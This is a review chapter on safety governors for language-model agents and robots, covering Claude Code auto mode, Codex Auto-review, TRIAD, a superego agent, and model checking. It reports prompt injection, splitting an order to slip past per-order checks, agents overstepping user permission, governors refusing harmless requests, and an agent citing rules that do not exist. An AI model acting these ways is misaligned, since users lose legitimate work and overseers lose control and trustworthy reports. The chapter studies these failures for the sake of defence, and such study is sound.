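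Governors for language-model agents rely on language models to different degrees. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions these governors check, describes several designs. Llama Guard is a guard model, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. GuardAgent turns a safety request into program code that checks the agent's actions. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a system that enforces fixed rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. The system can stop an action or run another one that the rule prescribes.

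Fixed rules work best for actions that are easy to name. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested AgentSpec with three default rules against destructive file deletion, sending data out and opening system files. In some of the test's failures, agents drifted from their role or rewrote their own goal, which none of the three rules covers. A governor that understands the task might notice such failures.

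### An agent that checks itself

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, argue that an agent should reason about the rules itself before it acts, as a conscientious employee does, instead of relying on an outside filter. They keep the rules in a store outside the agent, in four layers:

- *Global rules* apply to every agent.
- *Workflow rules* apply to all agents working on one process, such as purchasing.
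- *Agent rules* apply to one agent's role.
- *Situational rules* apply only under certain conditions, such as a security incident.

Before each call to the language model, a small program fetches the rules that apply and puts them in the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before its task. Most rules include a reason. An action has to satisfy every layer of rules, so a lower layer can add a restriction but cannot remove one set by a higher layer. Operators can change a rule without retraining the model.

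The system prompt also tells the agent to do the following before any action with real consequences:

1. State the action it intends to take.
2. Review the rules in its prompt.
3. Reason in writing about whether the action complies with all of them.
4. Choose to proceed, correct itself or escalate.

An agent corrects itself by revising its plan and going through the steps again, and escalates by stopping and handing the decision to a person. It must escalate if a global or workflow rule forbids the action outright, if the action is irreversible, or if it is unsure. A log stores the reasoning in every case.

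This design can block actions, and it directs deliberation by requiring the four steps. It does not weigh values or propose actions, so the agent has to find a replacement for any blocked action. It is only partly a separate module, because the rules and the log are outside the agent but the same model proposes and judges each action.

Bandara and colleagues tested the design on Flowr, a set of four agents that manage a supermarket chain's supplies. They wrote seven rules and four scenarios, and ran each scenario ten times with different wording:

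| Scenario | Right decision | Correct runs | Added time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sales data | Proceed | 10 | 0.4 s |
| Submit a $45,000 order | Escalate | 9 | 0.7 s |
| Contact a supplier who is not on the approved list | Correct itself | 9 | 0.9 s |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Escalate | 10 | 0.6 s |

The agents decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs. All 19 of their escalations were justified, but that count leaves out missed escalations. The agents escalated the $45,000 order to a person nine of the ten times they should have.

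Bandara and colleagues measured only the added time against a baseline, which was the same workflow without the rules. They compared their design with others using a checklist of features, such as layered rules, but did not run any other system on the scenarios. The results therefore do not support their claim that reasoning inside the agent produces more consistent compliance than outside enforcement. They base that claim partly on research about people who have internalised rules, but they accept that a language model does not internalise the rules in their design, because it reads them afresh each time.

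A few lines of code could also judge these scenarios without a language model. The code could check the size of an order, look up a supplier or read a disruption flag, and the wording of a request would not affect the result. In the supplier scenario, the rule allows contact only with suppliers on the approved list, so it covers the case. Bandara and colleagues nevertheless present the scenario as evidence that the agent can apply a rule's purpose to a case the rule doesn't cover.

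A better test would have an agent split the $45,000 order into five $9,000 orders to stay below the workflow's $10,000 limit for orders without approval. Code that checks one order at a time would miss this. This case could not have been tested with the seven rules, because a global rule already required confirmation for every purchase order.

An October 2026 paper with the same main title, *Think Before You Act*, separates the two roles. One model proposes a tool call, and a second chooses a verdict from a fixed set of answers. Code checks the relevant facts, and the first model gets feedback so that it can revise the call.

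### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs software. It originally asked its user to approve each risky command, and users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a governor that replaces the user's approval.

The governor receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, and a set of rules in ordinary language. The default rules cover more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, plus some exceptions. The governor does not receive the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. It also does not receive what the tools return, because a web page could contain text meant to manipulate the governor.

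It then works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, skip both stages.

When the governor blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. This governor mainly blocks actions but also directs the agent a little, much as Arkin's governor did when it reported a violated constraint to the mission planner.

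Anthropic measured each stage on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Real overreaching actions missed (52 cases) | Invented data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the wrongful blocks but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions as the first stage alone. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The first stage alone would be safer, but it blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, so a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 of them.

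Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the governor with human reviewers. In a coding study, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. They rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the governor blocked 89%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, which suggests that many of them don't read closely either.

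The governor does much worse when permission is ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test whose tasks put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. The governor missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions (81%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones (20%). This is a second-hand account of tasks designed to be difficult, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. They suggest the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do.

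OpenAI has a similar governor for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* as a separate agent that approves or denies actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says it receives the planned action and recent context. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says it evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, such as leaving the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex may work freely. It would not examine a harmful change inside the sandbox. Claude Code's governor has the same gap for edits inside a project, although a user can usually undo those.

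### Returning criticism instead of refusing

A veto works poorly when only part of a task is harmful. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material the agent reads. For example, a web page that an agent is summarising might contain an instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger. The agent should ignore the instruction and finish the summary, but a governor that can only allow or block may stop the summary as well as the email.

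Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, built a system called TRIAD for such cases. Its governor, Tri-Guard, reads the user's task, the history so far, the available tools, and the agent's plan and next action. It writes an analysis and then returns one of three verdicts:

- *Proceed:* the agent carries out the action.
- *Update:* the agent reads the analysis and writes a new plan, which Tri-Guard checks again. After three updates without approval, the run ends.
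- *Refuse:* the agent declines the task.

Tri-Guard is a small language model that Sun and colleagues trained on examples from 5,288 recorded runs. They tested it with four agents on 51 legitimate tasks, each combined with 40 malicious instructions. The instructions were either in the task or in the result of a tool call. The table gives averages over the four agents and both kinds of attack. TS-Guard, from *ToolSafe* (2026), judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether an action is linked to an attack and how safe the action is.

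| Governor in TRIAD | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent alone) | 74% | 28% | 5% |
| TS-Guard | 8% | 16% | 63% |
| Tri-Guard's model before training | 5% | 26% | 57% |
| Tri-Guard | 10% | 69% | 20% |

Every case contained a legitimate task, so each refusal left useful work undone. The untrained model stopped slightly more attacks than Tri-Guard, but agents completed far fewer tasks when it was the governor. A governor therefore needed to learn when a plan was worth correcting, as well as have the option to return criticism.

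Of 1,885 update verdicts, 93% led to approval or refusal after one revision. Sun and colleagues trained and tested Tri-Guard on the same broad kinds of attack, and left new kinds to later work.

Tri-Guard can block and direct the agent, but the agent has to come up with the new plan. It does not weigh values against each other, because its task is to separate the user's goal from the attacker's.

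### The superego agent

Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, designed a governor with broader powers, called a superego after Freud's term for the conscience. Users choose "constitutions", sets of rules in ordinary language for things such as a vegan lifestyle, Jewish dietary law or a company's policies. They also choose how strictly each one applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute requirement). A further set of rules, the universal ethical floor, always applies.

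The governor reads these rules together with the agent's plans and, where available, the agent's reasoning. It can allow an action, block it, suggest an alternative or ask the user. The strictness settings also require it to weigh one set of rules against another, so the design gives it all four powers. However, the published tests used only the ethical floor and mostly measured blocking.

One test used AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests and similar harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the refusal rates were:

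| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No governor | 72% | 2.3% |
| First version of the governor | 100% | 52.3% |
| After rewording its instructions | 96.6% | 2.3% |

The first version of the governor refused some requests on the grounds that the agent might lack the necessary tools. Under the new instructions, the governor was to judge whether the agent should do something, not whether it could, and to assume that people with access to an account are allowed to use it. Two main rounds of rewording were enough, without any training, which is an advantage of rules in ordinary language.

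However, Watson and colleagues reworded the instructions after studying refusals on the same benchmark, so the governor might refuse more harmless requests elsewhere. At an intermediate stage, they had reviewed 19 refusals of "harmless" requests and considered 11 justified, including one that looked like gift card fraud. The final version refuses so few requests that it must now allow most of those 11, so by their own judgement, part of the improvement in the last column is a loss of safety.

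The final version also missed six of 176 harmful requests. One was for the agent to search a clinic's email for people seeking illegitimate prescriptions and "confirm all paid ones via email". The governor classified this as fraud prevention, apparently without accounting for the agent's ability to send the confirmations. This suggests that a governor that only blocks needs information about what the agent can do, just as a proactive one does.

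To resolve conflicts between constitutions, Watson and colleagues are considering a rule that multiplies the importance of each violated constitution by the severity of the violation and minimizes the total. Like other weighted sums, this would have problems with values that share no common scale.

### Delay and false alarms

Checking fixed rules is much faster than running a language model. AgentSpec evaluates its rules in less than 3 milliseconds when an event triggers them, while a typical coding agent in the same tests ran for about 25 seconds. Bandara and colleagues' four steps add an average of 0.65 seconds to each action. TRIAD needs at least one extra model call for each step and another call to the agent for each revision.

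*VIGIL* (2026) combines the two approaches. A language model translates an agent's written instructions into formal statements, and a solver then checks the agent's actions against them. A full run takes 4.38 seconds. Translation takes up 92.5% of that time, but the system can store and reuse the translated statements. The check takes 0.27 seconds. A designer still has to make sure that the translation is right, because the solver will also enforce a mistranslated rule.

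Delay matters more for robots, because their surroundings keep changing while the governor checks an action. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much guard models slowed down agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. Safe tasks took about 20 times as long with the governor RoboSafe as with no governor. When Llama Guard checked written plans, safe tasks took slightly less time than with no governor, possibly because a blocked task ends early.

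On the same benchmark, false alarms caused most of the drop in completed safe tasks. Llama Guard raised false alarms in 18% of cases when it checked plans, compared with 3% when it checked what the agent perceived. Another guard model, EMBGuard, raised fewer false alarms about plans when it also saw the agent's camera image. This raised the share of safe tasks completed from 45% to 51%, compared with 62% without any governor. But the image also diluted the warning signs in the text, so more attacks got through.

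### Values trained into the model

Developers also try to build values into the agent's own model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and is then trained on the results. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement.

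Trained values can affect everything the model does, including the edits and sandboxed actions that governors skip. They require no second model and add no delay. They might also help in situations that no rule covers.

The argument for a separate governor is largely the one Jahn and colleagues made against a single policy. Bandara and colleagues add that training makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it, and that the effect can weaken under attack. A hospital and a supermarket can give the same model different governors, and each can change its rules the same day it decides to. Watson and colleagues chose a separate governor partly because it works with existing models, whereas training values into a model takes a lot of data and computing power. They acknowledge that running two systems adds work and that the governor must be capable enough to detect a plan's hidden purpose.

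A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows how much the model and the governor can each contribute. It used 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attacks succeeded when Codex ran with full access and 5.8% when it ran with its reviewer, Auto-review. Against Anthropic's latest Claude models, 0.09% succeeded without a governor and none succeeded with auto mode. The governor reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol substantially, but the Claude models already resisted nearly all of them without one.

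However, Claude models took the 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's own set although nobody had attacked them. In these cases, the agent was trying to help and went beyond what the user had allowed. A model can resist strangers' instructions very well and still misjudge what its own user has permitted, so training it to have good values does not remove the need for a governor.

### Errors that the governor shares with the agent

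A governor helps most when it detects the agent's mistakes. If both are language models, they may have learned from similar text and received similar training, so they may also make similar mistakes.

Suppose an agent takes an unauthorised action once in every 100 actions, and its governor would miss 5% of unauthorised actions picked at random. Of the 100 unauthorised actions in every 10,000, five would get through if the agent and governor made their mistakes independently. All 100 would get through if the governor always misread the user's instructions in the same way as the agent. A miss rate measured on invented attacks cannot distinguish between these cases, because the agent did not choose the actions in those attacks.

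Anthropic's figures fit this concern. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the invented leaks but 17% of the overreaching actions that Claude had actually attempted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the governor identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the governor treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. The agent, which, like the governor, ran on a Claude model, had presumably interpreted the request the same way. But the real cases may have been subtler than the invented ones, so the difference in miss rates does not prove that the agent and governor shared errors.

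TRIAD gives a weaker hint that a guard can share blind spots with the agent it checks. Tri-Guard learned from feedback written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Of the four agents tested, attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 when Tri-Guard was the guard (about 14%), but least often against it when TS-Guard was (about 6%). This would make sense if Tri-Guard had learned blind spots that the two OpenAI models share, though four agents are too few to tell.

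A designer can try to make the governor's errors more independent of the agent's by using a model from another developer or by giving the governor different information. Anthropic took the second approach. Its governor missed more of the overreaching actions when it could also read the agent's explanations and tool results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Hiding the agent's arguments prevents the agent from persuading the governor, but it does not help if the governor would have reached the same wrong conclusion by itself.

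Bandara and colleagues' design is the most exposed because one model does both jobs. In both of its errors, the agent had the right rules and recognised that its plan conflicted with them, but still reached the wrong verdict. Bandara and colleagues recommend adding fixed rules as a second safeguard for applications that need complete consistency.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

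An engineer can trace a BDI agent's decision to its beliefs and rules, but a language model's explanation is only more text from the same model. It can sound convincing without describing how the model reached its verdict.

When Watson and colleagues gave an agent 28 constitutions for planning a picnic, it used only a few of them and justified its plan with "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" constitutions that did not exist. The agent was the system being governed, but a governor built from a similar model could invent a rule in the same way. Ordinary code can check that a cited rule exists, but not whether the rule influenced the verdict.

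Records of the reasoning do not settle this either. Bandara and colleagues found the reasoning traces complete in all 40 runs, including the two with wrong decisions. Auto mode's first stage gives no reasons, so most of the actions auto mode approves have no explanation to examine. To train Tri-Guard, Sun and colleagues fixed the correct verdict for each example and discarded any GPT-5.4 analysis that reached a different one. This taught the governor to write analyses that lead to the right verdict, but nobody checked whether its verdicts depended on those analyses.

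An engineer could test a governor's stated reason by changing the fact it mentions and running the governor again. If the stated reason for blocking an email is that the recipient was not on an approved list, adding the recipient to the list should change the verdict, unless there is another reason to block it. Zhao and colleagues tested predictions similarly, by inverting them.

False reasons do more harm when the agent acts on them. Suppose a governor blocks an email because the attachment contains bank details, but gives the recipient as the reason. If the governor only vetoes the email, the details stay private. But an agent that acts on the stated reason might send the same attachment to someone on the approved list, which would expose the details unless the governor blocked that email too.

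## What can be proved about a governor, and how it can fail

Experiments test a governor only in the situations someone thought to set up. Model checking automatically searches all of a program's possible states to test whether a stated property always holds. The search has to finish, so the method suits small programs with explicit rules, such as BDI agents.

### Model checking on a small example

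Dennis explains the method with an agent that has two rules:

1. If you believe there is an obstacle, then stop.
2. If you believe there is a path, then follow it.

The property to check is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. Its sensors can give it four combinations of beliefs, and the model checker runs the agent on all of them. Assume that the agent uses the first rule that applies:

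| Believes there is an obstacle | Believes there is a path | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Stops |
| No | Yes | Follows the path |
| Yes | Yes | Stops |

The property holds in every row. If a programmer swapped the two rules, the agent would still behave correctly in the first three rows, but in the last it would follow the path towards the obstacle. The checker would report that row as a counter-example. A tester who tried obstacles and paths separately would miss the mistake.

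A real agent makes one decision after another, so when the checker reaches the end of one run, it goes back to the last point where the agent's information could have been different and tries another possibility. It repeats this until no possibilities are left.

The checker gives the agent every combination of beliefs, including some that might never occur, rather than simulating the road, so the result does not depend on how the world behaves. But the property covers only what the agent believes and tries to do.

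### Choosing the least unethical plan

Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster used model checking on Ethan, which ranks emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft by the principles they violate. They report proving that the agent never carries out a plan it has identified as unethical unless it has no ethical plan. If every plan violates some principle, it carries out the least unethical one. They published an extended account in 2016.

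Dennis lists three ways in which they varied the agent's situation:

- They left the plans unnamed and tried every combination of violated principles. The agent always chose the least unethical plan.
- They used a fixed set of plans with known effects, and varied which ones were available. The aircraft landed on a road only if there was no field to land in.
- They varied whether the plans succeeded. The agent still always chose the least unethical one.

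The result about roads and fields is the narrowest but the easiest for an outsider to judge, because a regulator who cannot read the agent's code can still say whether landing on a road should be a last resort. The result for unnamed plans shows only that the agent follows its ranking, whatever the ranking is.

"Knows" here refers only to what the aircraft believes. If it has no belief that there are people in a field, it can land on them without violating the property.

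### Checking the consequence engine

In 2015, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt Winfield's consequence engine in a form they could check. A physical arena has infinitely many positions, so they used the five-by-five grid mentioned earlier, with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that the humans never fell into the hole, because it was sometimes between the robot and a human. The researchers then proved a weaker property for each human: if the robot can always find a safe path to that human when it believes they are in danger, the human does not fall in.

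They had not expected to prove this for both humans, since a robot with two people in danger would have to leave one of them. The proof worked because of how the grid happened to be set up. The robot's first move was always to the same far corner, and whenever both humans were in danger, the hole was between the robot and the second human. The robot then had no safe path to the second human, so the property did not require it to rescue them. A property can therefore hold for reasons unrelated to good decisions, and anyone relying on it first has to find out why it holds.

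The researchers also exported the program to PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probability of an outcome. On the grid, the first human never fell into the hole and the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875, so both stayed out about 28% of the time. The real robot had done much worse, often rescuing neither proxy human. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the grid being much cruder than the real environment. PRISM's figure is exact for the grid but does not estimate the risk in the arena.

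They then checked the engine without any grid. It had to choose among four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: a human in the hole, a human in a collision, the robot in the hole, or the robot in a collision. This gives 65,536 cases. They proved, among other things, that:

- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action.
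- If it selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, every other action would put a human or the robot in the hole, or involve a human in a collision.

These results show that the engine follows its intended priorities whether or not the simulator's predictions are correct, so they do not show that a rescue will succeed.

### Checking a governor that proposes actions

Bremner and colleagues checked the decision module of their proactive governor, which chooses among tasks according to Asimov's laws. They compared the selected task with an alternative:

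- *Human safety:* if the selected task puts the human in significant danger, the alternative puts the human in greater danger.
- *Obedience:* if the selected task leaves the robot further from where a human told it to go, the alternative is worse for human safety.
- *Self-preservation:* if the selected task puts the robot in more danger, the alternative is worse for human safety or for obedience.

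With two tasks to choose from, the program had 1,192 states, and the checker confirmed each property in less than a minute. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the search after a week.

They also tried to prove that the module always selects a task. The checker soon found a counter-example in which task A was better than B, B was better than C, and C was better than A, so no task was best and the module selected none. Real distances cannot form such a loop, so the researchers excluded such cases. The checker then confirmed all the properties for three tasks, but checking each of the first three properties took between 64 and 77 hours and involved 1,708,076 states. Adding one task had multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400, even with the impossible cases excluded.

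In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue informally that the comparisons can never form a loop. Their argument assumes that no two tasks have exactly the same distance or time. The module selects a task only if it beats every other task, so if the two best tasks were tied on every measure, it would select neither. A rule for breaking ties would prevent this.

The result also covers only three tasks. Bremner and colleagues considered three enough because their planner adds three, but in the rescue experiments the module compared those three plus two from the controller, five in all. The result probably extends to five, since the module compares tasks in pairs, but this needs a separate argument.

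Someone also has to check the formulas. Under Bremner and colleagues' own definition of the comparison symbol, their printed formula for human safety requires that the selected task is *not* the safer one. This is probably a misprint, because the model checker would have rejected that property as soon as the module chose a safer task. An error in a formula that passed would be more serious, because people would rely on a proof of the wrong property.

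Engineers often have to rewrite a program by hand in a language that the checker accepts, and may change its behaviour by accident. Bremner and colleagues reduced this risk by writing software that translates the decision module's Python code automatically. The proof still leaves out the simulation and the planner, whose outputs it treats as given.

### Values that change with the situation

As in the earlier example, a home that scores "people leave the house" as slightly bad might not evacuate people during a fire. In Dennis and colleagues' 2021 design, each context has a condition, such as "there is a fire", and changes to the home's scores and goals that apply while the condition is true. During a fire, the score for leaving the house rises to 0.

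They tried this with two kinds of ethical reasoning. A utilitarian version of the home chose the action with the highest total score. A Kantian version ruled out any action that used someone merely as a means to an end, then used the scores to choose among the rest. If the children were noisy while a parent wanted to watch television, the utilitarian home turned on the games console to keep them quiet. The Kantian home did not, because the children gained nothing from the parent's programme, but it turned on the console when the parent wanted to wrap presents, because the children would benefit from those.

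For both versions, the researchers proved this property:

□(believes there is a fire → ◇ tries to evacuate the house)

The checker tried every combination of contexts and every order in which they could change. Such a check would be useful if residents could edit the home's values themselves. They can find out by trial and error whether they like a new rule about screen time, but they can't safely test the home's response to a fire that way. If an edit stopped the home from evacuating residents, the checker would show them a situation in which this happens.

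The property has gaps, though. Like the earlier formula about calling a nurse, it sets no deadline, and a home with a broken smoke detector satisfies it by doing nothing. It also requires the home only to try to evacuate people. In the version on Dennis's slides, people leave only if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see, so an attempt in the dark would satisfy the property and leave everyone inside.

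### What the proofs leave out

Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, so they aim to show that it acts for the right reasons. This slightly overstates the result, because the proof shows only that the agent's choices follow from its beliefs and the rules it was given.

Suppose a care robot's camera mistakes a frail patient for a laundry trolley. Pushing past a trolley violates none of the robot's rules, so it knocks the patient over without carrying out a plan it has classified as unethical. Wrong rules could also cause harm, even if the camera worked perfectly. If the designers had ranked prompt deliveries above the patient's safety, the checker would still confirm that the robot followed this ranking.

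Dennis asks what is left to prove if the people affected approve the rules in advance. She suggests checking that the program always picks the least bad option according to its theory, checking that it meets essential safety and legal requirements, and testing it in particular scenarios. The last two can expose bad rules as well as programming errors. For instance, the fire property would have failed for the home that refused to evacuate. But these two methods work only where someone already knows the right answer.

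Dennis and colleagues raise questions that cannot be answered by searching a program's states, such as whom the designers consult about values, whom they leave out, and when society's values should take precedence over an individual's.

A proof can also go out of date. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that checking before deployment is not enough for agents that learn, or for open systems, which new agents can join at any time. New information may lead an agent to adopt goals that its designers never examined, and repeating the full check whenever the agent learns something may be difficult or impossible. She proposes that running agents also check selected properties and correct themselves, for example by replacing a faulty component.

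Checks during operation cover what actually happens, but they may come too late, as when a robot detects that it is in a forbidden room only after entering it. They are more useful for testing the assumptions behind a proof. Bremner and colleagues describe how to build a monitor that detects when these assumptions no longer hold, so the system can react to the loss of its guarantee.

### How far each power can be checked

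The four powers leave different questions open, even when a checker has confirmed everything it can about a governor with explicit rules:

| Power | What a checker can confirm | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Block | No action that the rules forbid gets through | Whether the rules cover the situation |
| Weigh | The governor follows its own priorities | Whether the priorities and scores are right |
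| Propose | The governor picks the best of the options it has | Whether it missed a better option |
| Direct | The governor sets the terms that its rules require | What the governed system does within those terms |

Weighing is almost as easy to check as blocking if the governor ranks options by a fixed order of priority. Numerical scores are harder to check because they can take so many values that the search never ends. This was one reason Bremner and colleagues replaced a single combined score with separate comparisons.

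For proposals, the verification covers how the governor chooses between options but not how it finds them. Verifying the planner would require proving that it finds a safe meeting point whenever one exists, and that proof would need an accurate model of how people and robots move.

When a governor directs deliberation, much of the outcome depends on the governed system. An engineer could check that GRACE's moral module correctly derives the permitted types of action from its reasons. The guard can then stop some actions outside those types, but nobody can list everything a language model might write to a patient.

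What can be proved about a governor can depend more on how it is built than on how much control it has. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields direct a learning agent's choices, but each shield comes with a guarantee because an algorithm computes it from a specification and a model of the environment. A language model that only vetoes actions has no short list of rules to search. Engineers can verify the code around it, for instance by checking that a person takes over after three blocks, but they can't verify that the model will always interpret "do not share a patient's address" correctly.

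### A single point of failure

A module simple enough to verify is also easier for an attacker to understand. According to Slocombe and Dennis, Vanderelst and Winfield warn that delegating ethical decisions to one such module creates a single point of failure and a key target for hackers.

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a robot whose governor made it help a person in a guessing game, with a second robot standing in for the person. A very small change to how the governor evaluated outcomes made the robot compete with the person or mislead them. To help, the robot had to predict what the person would do and which outcome they wanted, and it could use the same predictions against them. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse, and that without legislation, work on ethical robots would increase the risk.

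This danger grows with the governor's powers. If an attacker disables a governor that can only veto actions, the robot behaves as it would have without one. If an attacker alters a governor that predicts people's behaviour and proposes actions, the robot may start to work against them.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical defence in which a robot would confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to deter a determined designer or hacker. It would probably work better against hackers than designers, because a designer can leave the check out.

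Dennis and colleagues offer a partial reply. They admit their method could encode unethical behaviour just as well, but they think readable rules make it harder to develop and deploy a deliberately unethical system. An inspector can compare a short set of rules with an approved copy, whereas a harmful change spread through a neural network would be much harder to recognise. Removing the separate module would therefore remove both an obvious target and the easiest place to look for tampering. Adding a second governor helps only if the two fail in different circumstances, and two language models may make the same mistakes.

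A governor can also fail without being attacked, for example if its software crashes. If Arkin's governor crashed, the robot should be unable to fire, whereas a robot with Winfield's engine would carry on without it. Stopping is the better default for a weapon. The choice is harder for a care robot, because stopping completely may leave a patient without help.

### Whether a simple governor can judge a more capable system

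A governor can enforce a narrow limit on a system more capable than itself. For example, a simple rule can stop a robot from opening the medicine cabinet, however clever its plan for reorganising the ward. The rule works as long as every command to open the cabinet goes through the governor and describes the action accurately.

Indirect harm is much harder to detect. Slocombe and Dennis point out that the robot in the *Murderbot* story that cannot kill its owner can still ask another robot for help that might lead to her death. Something similar could happen in a real system without any intent to kill. If the system searches for ways to reach its goal and the governor blocks one, the search may find another that the governor does not recognise, and a better planner will find more of them. For example, it might split a large purchase into several small ones.

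Designers could make the governor more capable too, but it would then be harder to verify. Bremner and colleagues' checker already had difficulty with a choice among three tasks. A governor that accounted for indirect harm would have to evaluate long sequences of actions and people's possible responses to them, which are far too many to check exhaustively.

A compromise is to use two governors. A small, verified one would make the final decision on a few grave actions that are easy to identify, and a more capable but unverified one would judge everything else. The small governor would limit the damage from the other's mistakes, but only for the harms it covers. Designers can also reduce what either governor has to judge by giving the system fewer abilities, for example by not giving a robot the key to the medicine cabinet.

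### Who answers for a governed decision

Vanderelst and Winfield regard robots as tools and hold that humans must always be responsible for the robots' behaviour. That rules out blaming the governor, but several people may have shaped its decision.

Suppose a care robot predicts that a resident is about to walk onto a wet floor. It steps in front of her, and she trips over it. The responsibility could lie with different people, depending on what went wrong:

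- If the decision module broke its own priorities, its developer is the first person to ask. A sound proof makes this explanation unlikely.
- If the resident was going somewhere else, the fault may lie with whoever designed or tested the prediction software.
- If the danger threshold was so high that the robot interrupted almost every walk, whoever chose the threshold has to justify it. This may be the care home.
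- If the developer had warned that the robot was not suitable for crowded corridors, the care home has to explain why it used the robot in one.

The log in an ethical black box could help to distinguish these cases, but it would not show whether the threshold was reasonable.

The governor's power also affects who is responsible for harm. If the controller proposes a harmful action and the governor fails to veto it, the developers of both contributed to the harm. In the wet-floor case, the governor proposed the action itself, so the controller's developer bears much less responsibility.

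Responsibility is hardest to divide when a governor sets terms and leaves the choice to the governed system. In the GRACE therapy example, the assistant was free to report the danger or to respect the patient's wish. If the assistant did nothing and the patient died, its developer could say that the governor had permitted this, and the governor's developer could say that the assistant had made the choice. The operator could prevent this dispute by naming, before deployment, a person who must decide such conflicts. That person would need enough time and information to decide well.

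A proof should not by itself settle who is to blame for harm. Dennis and colleagues warn against treating their techniques as a complete solution to ethical AI, but a manufacturer has a motive to present a "formally verified" governor as one. If a robot that supposedly cannot act unethically causes harm, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would treat the harm as evidence of a defect. With a proof about the decision module, the manufacturer can reasonably argue that the defect is not in that module, but it could still be in the sensors, the predictions or the rules.
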